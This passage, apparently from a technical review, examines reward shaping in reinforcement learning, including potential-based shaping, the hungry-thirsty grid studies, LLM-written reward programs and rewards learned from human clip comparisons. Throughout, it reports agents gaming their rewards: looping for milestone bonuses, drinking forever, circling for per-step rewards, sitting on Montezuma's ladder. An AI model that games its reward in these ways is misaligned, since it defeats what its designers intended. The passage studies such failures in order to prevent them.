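| As a potential | −1 | −0.5 | 1.12 |

When the bonus is defined through a potential, it leaves every long-run average reward per step unchanged. An agent that stays at the means doesn't raise the potential, so it gets no bonus and still loses 1 per step. Any potential, however badly chosen, leaves the averages unchanged. Over n steps without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). This sum can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest potential, so its average per step approaches zero as n grows.

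Rewarding the agent for arriving at the means is safe in the original model, because the agent can't arrive there a second time without passing through the end. Adding a doorway makes the same reward disastrous, because the agent can leave the means and return to collect the reward again without reaching the end. The bicycle task had the equivalent of a doorway everywhere, since a cyclist can turn round at any point.

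An agent can repeatedly collect a reward for being at a milestone if it can stay there or come back. It can repeatedly collect a reward for each approach if it can easily back off and approach again. Neither method works with a reward for net progress. How much harm repeated collection does still depends on properties of the task such as P1 and P2.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if a shaping reward doesn't have the potential-based form, there is some environment, with some true reward, in which every policy that is optimal with the shaping is suboptimal under the true reward. Roughly, the shaping rewards around some loop don't cancel, and one can construct an environment where the agent can follow that loop and the true reward is too small to outweigh what it gains there. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, this is only a partial converse, since the proof makes an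 assumption about the transitions, and the other half of the result goes back to work by Porteus in 1975. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing how the environment works therefore needs the potential-based form. One who knows the environment may not, since the one-way subgoals that Zhai and colleagues describe are safe from loops even without a potential.

A potential can also reward milestones if the state records which ones the agent has reached. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent must pick up four flags in order on a grid and then go to an exit. The state includes the number of flags collected so far. Each new flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the journey, but walking over an old flag doesn't change it.

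The designer could have set the boat's potential to the number of different targets it had hit, so a target that reappeared in the lagoon would have added nothing the second time. But the potential must be bounded. If the designer used the running score as the potential, then without discounting F would equal the points for each hit, and the boat would go back to hitting the same targets in the lagoon.

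### Where the guarantee needs care

The cancelling sum leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) at the end, and this term is harmless only if it vanishes or is the same for every policy. It may not vanish in practice, because most training runs end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, moving to the first earns 1,000γ and moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.99 that is 990 against 109.9, so the agent picks the wrong state, as it does for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.10).

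The remedy is to count the potential as zero in whatever state the run ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. The shaping reward for the last step then cancels the potential built up during the run. Grześ had earlier proposed setting only that last shaping reward to zero, but this doesn't work, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier.

The settlement can look perverse. Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal, its potential is minus its distance to the goal, there is no discounting, and time runs out 400 metres short. The agent has earned 600 points for its approach and must receive another 400 for stopping. But shaping also gives a total of 1,000 points to an agent that reaches the goal and to one that falls over at the start, so it favours none of them. If the designer leaves the settlement out, the agent earns extra for ending a run close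 to the goal. That can change which policy is best, but the agent collects this extra reward only once per run, so leaving the settlement out is usually a smaller mistake than offering a reward the agent can collect on every lap.

Trouble can also arise if the potential changes during training, as it will when the designer learns it from data. Suppose a milestone has a potential of 5 when the agent arrives, and the designer revises it to 3 before the agent leaves. If the agent gains 5 on arrival and loses 3 on departure, it keeps 2. A 2012 extension mentioned in *Reward Shaping* covers potentials that vary over time. When the agent leaves a state, the designer has to subtract the potential it received for entering, even if the estimate has since changed.

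The third thing to check is the discount factor, which must be the same in F as in training. Leaving it out reduces F to the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like a measure of net progress but lets the agent collect reward repeatedly. Suppose that an agent trained with γ = 0.99 gains 10 points of potential and loses them 50 steps later. The loss is discounted to 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6, so the agent is ahead by almost 4 and can do it again. Including γ in F removes this advantage by subtracting 1% of the potential for every step that the agent holds on to it.

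The opposite mismatch, in which F contains γ = 0.99 but the agent is trained without discounting, can be worse. If the potential is again minus the distance to the goal, an agent that stays 1,000 metres away earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points per step, indefinitely. At 2,000 metres it would earn 20, so an agent with no time limit would do best to ride away from the goal.

In general, if the designer computes F with discount factor γ_d but trains the agent with γ_t, the agent receives an additional reward of (γ_d − γ_t)Φ(s′) on every step. This rewards the agent for its position, which the designer used a potential to avoid.

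### Potentials written by language models

Designers now use language models to write potentials. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to divide a robot task into subtasks and write a program that calculates overall progress from the robot's state. The robot's reward is the discounted change in progress plus a bonus for success. On two simulated tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, their method succeeded nearly every time, while the baseline methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. These results are evidence of faster learning. The protection against loops comes from the theorem, and there is good reason to rely on it here because the progress function depends only on the state and stays the same throughout training. But the published formula doesn't set the potential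 to zero when a run ends, so a run that times out could keep some credit for its final position.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model score an agent's progress on its current subgoal from 0 to 1. They use these scores as the potential because the scores may be wrong. When they tested a model's plans for 20 grid-world tasks, the plans contained on average only 55% of the subgoals that people had listed, plus about five per plan that people had not listed. Some earlier systems let a language model write the reward function freely, so a mistake in it can change what the agent should do. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that with a potential, bad scores can only slow learning.

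Their construction doesn't quite achieve this. They check it on a three-state task in which finishing takes two moves and is worth 0.9 after discounting at γ = 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the leftover potential of the final state. It does no harm in any of their four tests, but a potential of −2 at the final state and 0 elsewhere would reduce the value of finishing to 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72. An agent that never finishes can keep its loss to about 0.47, so it would do better not to finish. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce this failure, though they could still make the agent prefer the wrong ending when there are two, as in the example from Grześ.

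The other gap opens when the subgoal changes. The formula adds the potential of the agent's new state under the old subgoal, and the next step subtracts the potential of the same state under the new one. An agent that has just picked up a key, for example, receives a full point for completing "get the key", and the next step subtracts nothing because the agent has made no progress on "open the door". It keeps the point, so in effect the designer has rewarded a milestone. This is harmless as long as the plan only moves forward. But the system also requests a new plan from the language model at regular intervals and after failures, and if the agent can drop the key, it may end up fetching the key again under a new plan and earning another point. To close the gap, the designer can score the new state under the new subgoal, and add the number of completed subgoals to the potential so that finishing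 one isn't penalized.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, chose to train a controller for language-model agents only on the quality of the finished task, without progress rewards. They prove that potential-based rewards would be safe if the final potential is zero, but that a bonus for an action such as checking or revising can change the best policy.

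## Food, water, keys and doors: when a reward for a means helps

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This guarantee matters most for an agent that can get close to that policy. Some agents can't, because they have too little time to learn, plan only a few steps ahead or lack information they need. Such an agent may do better with a reward that treats a means as an end than with the true reward.

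In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an agent lives on a 6×6 grid with inner walls, food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A meal keeps hunger away for one step. After a drink, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average. Its fitness score rises by 1 for each step on which it isn't hungry, and drinking adds nothing directly. Food and water stay in the same corners throughout the agent's 75,000-step life, but the corners vary from one life to the next.

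### The price of thirst

Singh and colleagues searched for the reward function that would lead a learning agent to the highest score. They tried 3,240 functions, each of which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and simulated lifetimes in randomly chosen layouts. The agent used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The best function they found was this one:

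| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent gets far more reward for eating than for anything else, but when hungry it also loses 0.04 less per step if it isn't thirsty, which amounts to a small reward for a means. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, and scores peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too rarely.

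If only eating earns reward, a drink doesn't change the agent's estimates until the agent has drunk, crossed the grid and eaten before getting thirsty again. It has to do this by luck, probably several times, before it learns that water is worth visiting. With a penalty for thirst, the first drink improves the next reward. Negative rewards also encourage exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, so a small penalty for hunger at every step makes actions it hasn't tried look better than those it has. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is why functions that gave exactly 0 for hunger did very poorly.

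### Learners with limits

With unlimited time, rewarding only eating would have been enough, since Q-learning eventually finds the best policy in a world like this. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalize this explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that an added reward compensates for a limit of the learner, and that which reward helps depends on the limit.

In one experiment, Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues rewarded it for eating worms and also for taking actions it hadn't taken recently in its current place, which are a means of coming across worms. A bird that plans zero steps acts at random whatever the reward. One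 that plans eight or more steps can always plan as far as the next worm, and does best with a reward for worms alone. For birds that plan between one and seven steps, the added reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's own goal.

The gap is much wider when the bird can't see the worm until it reaches it. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but assumes that what it observes now is all it needs to know. It keeps expecting food where it once found some, and gets stuck. In 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for worms ate about one, a bird that moved at random ate about 60, and a bird rewarded for both worms and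 neglected actions ate about 409. In longer runs of the same world, Sorg and colleagues found that a bird that kept track of where the worm could be did better still, eating 0.115 worms per step compared with 0.075 for the bird with the added reward.

Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping can't repair a limit of this kind. The bird finds the best plan according to its own faulty model, and a potential doesn't change which plan is best in any model, so the bird would behave as before. The argument doesn't apply to a bird that sees the worm but plans only three steps ahead. A potential based on closeness to the worm would estimate what lies beyond the third step, and the bird would head the right way. Potential-based shaping can therefore help a short-sighted agent and still guarantee that the best plan stays the same, but a designer may have to give up that guarantee to help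 an agent with the wrong model.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Singh and colleagues needed thousands of simulated lifetimes to find their penalty of 0.04, but designers usually rely on judgement and a few training runs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent for the hungry-thirsty world, now with 200-step episodes. Participants chose the four reward numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings. Those whose agents ranked in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6×6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4×4 one.

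Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy kept hunger away as well as the best policy for the true reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that fails in at least one layout even if the agent learns perfectly.

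One of them gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when one need was met and 1 when both were. A hungry agent could therefore get 0.5 per step by standing at the water and drinking. It could instead walk to the food after each drink, eat until thirsty and return. If the food is *d* steps away, the agent arrives before it is thirsty with probability 0.9ᵈ and then eats ten times on average. If it turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty, round trips, including failed ones, take 21 − 10 × 0.9ᵈ steps on average. On the 4×4 grid, *d* ranges from 3 to 9.

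| Steps from water to food | Meals per step, round trips | This participant's reward per step, round trips | This participant's reward per step, drinking forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The calculation agrees with the test by Booth and colleagues, where this reward passed in the easier layout and failed in the harder one. The setup resembles the three-state model. Water is a means where the agent can stay, food is an end it can't reach often, and a longer walk has the same effect as a smaller ε. The function that Singh and colleagues found is much safer. Even on the 6×6 grid with 16 steps between water and food, it gives about 0.03 per step for round trips and −0.01 for drinking forever.

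The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Only 30% of participants made such a remark, while 83% talked about how good it was to be in each state and set the numbers accordingly. One reasoned that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, and submitted 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for fed but thirsty. This makes sense as a judgement of value, since an agent that isn't thirsty can go on to eat several times, but using these numbers as rewards makes drinking forever the best policy.

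These remarks suggest that means get into a reward because people who are asked for a reward tend to give something closer to a value. Participants didn't need to add to the true reward, since all the available algorithms could learn from it in this world, but 97% did. The format may have encouraged them, because it required a number for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and people filling these in are likely to rank them.

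### A reward that suits one learner

Booth and colleagues also found that how well a reward function works can depend on the learner. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors (γ) and, for each γ, ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it were free of hunger more than four times as often with γ = 0.8 as with γ = 0.99.

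Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One participant's reward led to 232,055 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes with DDQN, and 107 with A2C, both standard algorithms. These figures are averages of ten runs and were chosen because they were so far apart. The gap shrank but remained large when Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 times. The bounds they report imply averages of about 139,000 and 15,000, or roughly 28 hunger-free steps per episode with DDQN and 3 with A2C.

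The study's main figure for this problem, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting, is less solid. They counted a participant as having overfitted if some reward the participant had tried and dropped did clearly better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted. But "clearly better" meant 20,000 more hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, which is only 4 per episode, and a participant who had tried four rewards could meet the criterion in any of nine comparisons (three dropped rewards, each with three algorithms). The comparisons also left out the algorithm settings the participant had chosen for the reward.

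Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two reward functions. One defines the task and stays fixed as the measure of success. The other is used to train the agent, and designers can tune it like any other setting of the learning algorithm. This would have helped with the boat race, where OpenAI used the same score for both purposes.

A reward fitted to a learner's limits in one task can also work in another. Sorg and colleagues built a grid with a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell two squares apart, and found a reward that made it avoid places where it predicted badly. They then used this reward in a different grid, where a fan blew the agent away from the food. The agent got 0.078 worms per step there, close to the 0.081 it got with a reward tuned for that grid and well above the 0.034 with a reward for worms alone. The agent had the same limit in both grids, a model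 that was wrong in one area, and it did best by avoiding that area.

### Language models as reward designers

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of experts to design rewards. They tested it on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that reward an agent only for finishing the task. In the DoorKey worlds, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a description of each task and wrote a program that added rewards along the way. In the "one-shot" condition, an agent trained on the first version for 3,000 episodes. In the "refined" condition, the model was first given the results of 500-episode training runs and could revise its program up to three times.

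The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs, for six of the nine grid worlds. The worlds are ordered by how well the agent did without help.

| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Refined | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
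| LavaGap-S5 | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

The pattern resembles the one Sorg and colleagues found for planning depth. The added rewards helped most where the agent almost never finished the task without them but could still manage each step, and hardly at all where the task was out of reach. In the three worlds where the agent did best without added rewards, every kind of added reward left its performance about the same or worse. The two DoorKey worlds give the clearest comparison because they differ only in grid size. On the small grid, the agent finds the goal without any reward for the key or the door, so a badly written reward can only do harm. The drop was larger on LavaGap-S5, where the agent must find a gap in a strip of lava, but Wang and colleagues don't establish its cause.

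Wang and colleagues did find a cause for some of the failures elsewhere. One program for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a lot of reward and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, where a reward received at every step outweighs the reward for finishing. Another program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step on which the agent held the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. An agent trained on this program succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. After three revisions, which removed the reward for holding the key among other changes, the success rate was 99% in full training.

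### A warning rule and its false alarms

To catch flooding early, Wang and colleagues flag the reward if, after the short trial run, the agent earns more than 0.5 per episode on average but succeeds less than 20% of the time. An agent that earns 0.02 per step forward reaches 0.5 after 25 such steps in an episode. The rule takes little computation, but it needs a measure of success separate from the reward.

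The rule also flags rewards that work. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door, each only once per episode. An agent that has learned to get through the door but hasn't yet found the goal earns 1 per episode and never succeeds, although it is close to succeeding. Something like this may have happened in KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched the rule off, though they did only three runs with the rule and three without. Simulated running tasks have no success condition, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and the rule raised an alarm every time. The language model responded by removing rewards that had been useful.

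The rule also doesn't explain much of the improvement. In the example with the 0.01 reward for holding the key, the 29% success rate was too high to trigger the rule, but the model removed the reward anyway. Every request for a revision included a reminder not to reward each step, and the one-shot request did not. Success on DoorKey-8×8 was 68.6% when Wang and colleagues gave the model only the trial results, 87.6% when they added the reminder, and 97.6% when they also added the specific warnings. Each figure comes from ten runs, so the difference between 87.6% and 97.6% could be chance.

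In a stricter comparison, the one-shot model received the same reminders and a full description of the task's programming interface. Haiku's first attempt reached 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's reached 99.5%, leaving almost nothing to refine. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between one-shot and refined rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Choosing the best of three independent first attempts reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8.

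These controls weaken the case for refinement but not the case for rewarding means. Without any added reward, success on DoorKey-8×8 stayed at 4.7% even when the agent trained for 4,500 episodes, as many as the refined condition used in total. With hand-written rewards, it reached 100%. Rewarding the key and the door made the agent finish almost every time, and several ways of getting a decent reward worked.

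### When to stop paying

Rewarding a means is therefore most justified when the learner would otherwise hardly ever achieve the end. But the reward is fitted to that learner at that stage of learning. The same reward values can fail with another algorithm, a different discount factor or a longer walk from the water to the food, and they can become unhelpful to the same agent once it has learned more.

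In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a simulated robot-arm task. Agents trained from the start on a reward close to the real task reached an average peak success rate of 21.5% but ended training at 2.2%. Those that began with a reward for intermediate progress and then switched to the closer one peaked at 38.9% and ended at 16.3%. When the first phase was twice as long, they peaked at 23.3% and ended at 8.9%. Each average comes from eight runs, which varied widely. No single switching time was best for all the candidate rewards written by language models.

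Wu and colleagues also found that reward rankings from short trial runs were unreliable while the agent was still weak. The agent hadn't yet reached the situations in which the rewards differed, so the reward that ranked best early could be the wrong one for later training. This is a problem for any warning rule based on a short trial, because a designer wants the warning early, when the agent is least capable. Wang and colleagues saw some sign of this in KeyCorridor, where trials of 800 episodes led to success in all three full training runs, while trials of 300 and 500 episodes led to average success rates of 49% and 40%.

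## Montezuma's Revenge: learning a reward from human choices between clips

In the cases so far, a game company, a researcher or a language model wrote the reward for the means. When a program instead learns a reward function from human choices, that function can reward means without anybody having decided that it should. The usual example comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues explain this as conflation, in that the learned function rewarded the agent for being in a valuable place.

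Marklund and colleagues attribute this agent to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), while Van Roy's lecture notes attribute it to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The 2017 paper made the method popular, but its seven Atari games don't include Montezuma's Revenge, so the agent must come from the 2018 paper. The text of that paper never mentions a ladder, so the source seems to be one of the videos that Ibarz and colleagues published with it.

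### Clips of 1.7 seconds

Both groups trained two neural networks side by side. One plays the game. The other, the reward model, takes in the screen and outputs a number, which the player receives as its reward. To train the reward model, a rater watches two clips of the agent's play, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to judge. The method assumes that the rater picks the first clip with probability

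$$\sigma\big(\hat r(s_1)+\dots+\hat r(s_n)-\hat r(s'_1)-\dots-\hat r(s'_n)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where s₁ to s_n are the states in the first clip and s′₁ to s′_n those in the second. The sum of the rewards inside a clip is its partial return. If one clip's partial return is higher by 1, the rater should pick it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the actual choices as well as possible.

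The agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye from choices alone, so Ibarz and colleagues also gave it recordings of an expert player to imitate. A full run took 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons, so the rater saw less than 1% of the play. In most runs the rater was a program that picked whichever clip earned more points and called a tie if neither earned any.

The agent never received the score, so Ibarz and colleagues could use it to check the learned reward. Reward models trained on the program's choices mostly tracked the score well over stretches of 1,000 steps and less closely over stretches of 25. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached about 3,000 points, compared with 4,640 for a similar agent trained on the score itself. In Private Eye, it scored higher than the agent trained on the score, with 52,000 points against 42,500.

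In a follow-up experiment, Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and a third game, Hero, the new agent's learned reward rose while its score collapsed. The agent that paced below the suspect's window in Private Eye comes from this follow-up, and the one on the ladder probably does too. A reward model could therefore match the score well on the play of the agent it was trained alongside and still fail when a new agent tried other things.

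Ibarz and colleagues found that such exploits persisted only when they froze the reward model. If comparisons continue during training, the rater soon sees clips of the exploit and makes choices that correct the reward.

### Foresight or bad timing?

Marklund and colleagues attribute the ladder to human foresight, since people prefer clips that end near the key. But the frozen reward models probably weren't trained on human choices. Ibarz and colleagues chose them from the best of several runs, and only one run per game used human raters on the full schedule. The program that replaced the human raters counts only the points scored within a clip, so it wouldn't favor a clip for ending near the key.

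The descriptions of the videos suggest another cause. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of agents that exploited their rewards, credits them to Jan Leike, who worked on both papers. According to the list, the reward model in Montezuma's Revenge gives reward too early, for a move that looks likely to get the key but doesn't. The entry for Private Eye is almost the same, with a suspect in place of the key.

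The learned reward could arrive too early. If a clip contains the key, the choice shows only that something in those 25 steps earned points. An agent that imitates an expert nearly always takes the key right after jumping towards it, so the jump and the key mostly appear together, and a reward for either one fits the choices. A clip that stopped between the two would show that the jump alone earns nothing, because the program would call it a tie with a clip in which nothing happens, but such clips are rare among a few thousand random ones. A new agent that hasn't learned to jump like an expert can then earn the reward with a jump that looks right but misses the key.

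Christiano and colleagues found a helpful version of this. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 choices made by a program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that this was because the learned reward is positive for any behavior that is usually followed by high reward. Marklund and Van Roy cite this result as a sign that human choices depend on anticipated reward, but the choices in this experiment came from a program, not from people.

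With either cause, a state is rewarded because of what usually follows it, so the ladder is still a fair example of the harm. The agent could stay at the means indefinitely but rarely reached the end. (Marklund and colleagues go further and say that the agent couldn't reach the end twice because the game is over after the level. But training ran one game into the next without telling the agent, so there would have been another key to fetch.) The ladder is much weaker evidence that human foresight produces such rewards.

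### What the human raters did

The runs with real people are better evidence of origin. Ibarz and colleagues told the raters, who were contractors, to judge only what they could see in the clip, but the raters looked ahead and preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

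In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent then sometimes gained by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Hitting the ball is clearly a means to scoring, though the raters may not have come up with this preference alone. The guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for their own Breakout raters lists hitting the ball first, before breaking any blocks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters punished deaths, which don't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. Labelling errors also contributed to that failure, since people mislabelled 5 to 10% of comparisons and this game is unusually sensitive to errors.

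Rewarding progress towards a goal helped in other games. Christiano and colleagues report that human raters of the racing game Enduro rewarded any progress towards passing another car. The agent trained on their choices did much better than one trained on the actual score, which learned little because it rarely passed a car by luck. Rewards for the key and the door helped on the larger DoorKey grid for the same reason.

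More comparisons during training are unlikely to correct a rater who looks ahead. The program counts no points in a clip of an agent standing on a ladder, so the learned reward for standing there falls. But a person who likes the top of the ladder will like it again in the next clip, and nobody can tell from a 1.7-second clip that the agent has been there for an hour. The pits formed even though the contractors supplied new choices about every six hours.

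### When choices reveal value instead of reward

Van Roy describes a grid where the only reward is at a treasure. If people judged clips by partial return, they would be indifferent between any two clips that stop short of it. Real people would presumably prefer the one that gets closer. Marklund and Van Roy therefore model the rater as using the bootstrapped return, which replaces the reward of the clip's last state with its value:

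$$r(s_1)+\dots+r(s_{n-1})+V(s_n)$$

Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues describes what happens when the rater judges clips by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return. It covers clips of two states, the shortest useful length, and compares only clips with the same first state. Suppose both clips start in s₀, and one goes to a and the other to b.

The rater picks the first with probability σ(r(s₀) + V(a) − r(s₀) − V(b)). The reward of s₀ cancels, which leaves σ(V(a) − V(b)). The learner predicts σ(r̂(s₀) + r̂(a) − r̂(s₀) − r̂(b)), or σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)). With unlimited data, the learner's error is smallest when its predictions equal the true probabilities. Setting r̂ equal to V achieves this for all pairs at once, so any best fit has to achieve it too. Since σ gives different outputs for different inputs, it follows that

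$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=V(a)-V(b)$$

This holds for any two states that the rater compares directly, and for any two linked by a chain of comparisons. If such chains link all the states, the learned reward is the value plus a constant, and the true reward no longer appears in it.

In the three-state model, two kinds of comparison are enough to learn the reward. From the common state, the rater compares a clip in which the agent reaches the means with one in which it is still waiting. From the means, the rater compares staying there with going on to the end. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the learned reward is 16.76 higher for the means than for the common state, and another 2.12 higher for the end.

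No real dataset could measure the first gap, because the rater would choose the waiting clip only about once in 19 million comparisons. But the learned reward can do harm without being accurate. If the learner gets the 2.12 right, the agent stays at the means whenever the learned gap between the means and the common state exceeds 2.12/15, or about 0.14. A rater who preferred the means in only 54% of comparisons would produce a gap that large.

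Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state model in general. If the rater's values are correct, the agent always ends up with the worst possible average of −1, provided that

$$M>\frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

For ε = 1/15, the bound is about 1.08. The end is worth reaching only if M is above 1, so almost any end worth reaching satisfies the bound. The bound grows as the wait gets shorter, to 2.3 at ε = 1/2 and 14.3 at ε = 0.9. It is far weaker than Theorem 1's requirement of a large M and a small ε, because that theorem covers a reward with only a trace of value, whereas the reward here consists entirely of value.

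### Longer clips

Marklund and colleagues say that with longer clips the standard method recovers a mixture of reward and value, which still leads to severe misalignment. They don't prove this, and a small calculation suggests that it depends on the task.

Let the rater compare n steps of waiting in the common state with n steps of staying at the means. In each clip, the rater counts the reward n − 1 times and the value once, while the learner spreads the total evenly over n steps. The learned gap is therefore

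$$\hat r(\text{means})-\hat r(\text{common})=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)(-1)+\frac1n\,(16.76)$$

so the share of value is 1/n. To place the end, let the rater also compare n steps at the means with a clip that moves on to the end at the last step. That gap stays at 2.12 for every length, and the agent again stays at the means if the first gap is above 0.14.

| States in the clip | Share of value in the gap | Learned gap, means over common state | What the agent does |
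|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16.76 | stays at the means |
| 2 | 50% | 7.88 | stays at the means |
| 5 | 20% | 2.55 | stays at the means |
| 15 | 6.7% | 0.18 | stays at the means |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.11 | makes round trips |
| 25 | 4% | −0.29 | makes round trips |

Longer clips help because the rater has to watch the tedious part. The agent goes back to making round trips once the visible tedium of the means, counted as 1 per step, roughly outweighs the reward the rater expects to follow. With M = 1000 and ε = 0.001, this requires clips of almost a thousand steps.

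On the ladder, however, standing at the top and standing at the bottom both earn nothing, so the first term in the formula is zero and the top keeps a positive learned reward at any clip length. How much the agent can collect by standing there depends on the clip's length relative to the agent's planning horizon. Ibarz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, with which the weights on all future steps add up to 100. If their raters had judged by bootstrapped return, an agent trained on 25-step clips could have collected four times (100/25) the difference in value between top and bottom just by standing still. With clips of more than 100 steps, the total would have been less than that difference.

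Longer clips also have a drawback if the problem is bad timing, because the learner can infer less from them about which steps earned the reward. Raters need more time to judge them, too. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and chose the shortest length at which raters no longer spent most of their time working out what was going on. They did not choose it to keep value out of the reward.

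The mixture depends on which clips the rater sees as well as on their length. In an example by Marklund and Van Roy, one action has a reward of 0 and another a reward of 0.5. The rater sees the first in a clip that ends in a state worth 1, and the second in a clip that ends in a state worth −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the rater usually picks the worse action. If the data contain enough pairs like this, a learner that assumes partial return will rank the two actions in the wrong order.

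### Learning reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the learner assume bootstrapped returns too, and estimate both a reward function r and a value function V from the same choices. It then trains the agent on r alone. The learner can separate the two functions because a state in the middle of a clip contributes its reward, while a state at the end contributes its value.

Their justification rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses what the person wants in the long run, ranking endless futures, including uncertain ones, by average reward and breaking ties by the surplus over that average. The second is that people compare two clips by imagining how each would continue, and prefer the clip whose whole imagined future they prefer. The policy and the workings of the world they imagine can be wrong, but must be the same for every clip and lead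 to the same long-run mix of states from any starting point.

Under these axioms, the alignment theorem guarantees that some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the person's preferences between clips through bootstrapped returns. It also guarantees that in any such pair, r ranks the endless futures in the same order as the person does.

For the first part, the surplus of an imagined future is the sum of the rewards inside the clip, each minus the imagined average, plus the value of the last state. A false belief changes that value and the average, but subtracting the same average from every reward doesn't change any ranking. The second part is plausible because in very long clips the rewards add up while the final value counts only once, so an r that fits choices between clips of all lengths can't be far wrong about the long run.

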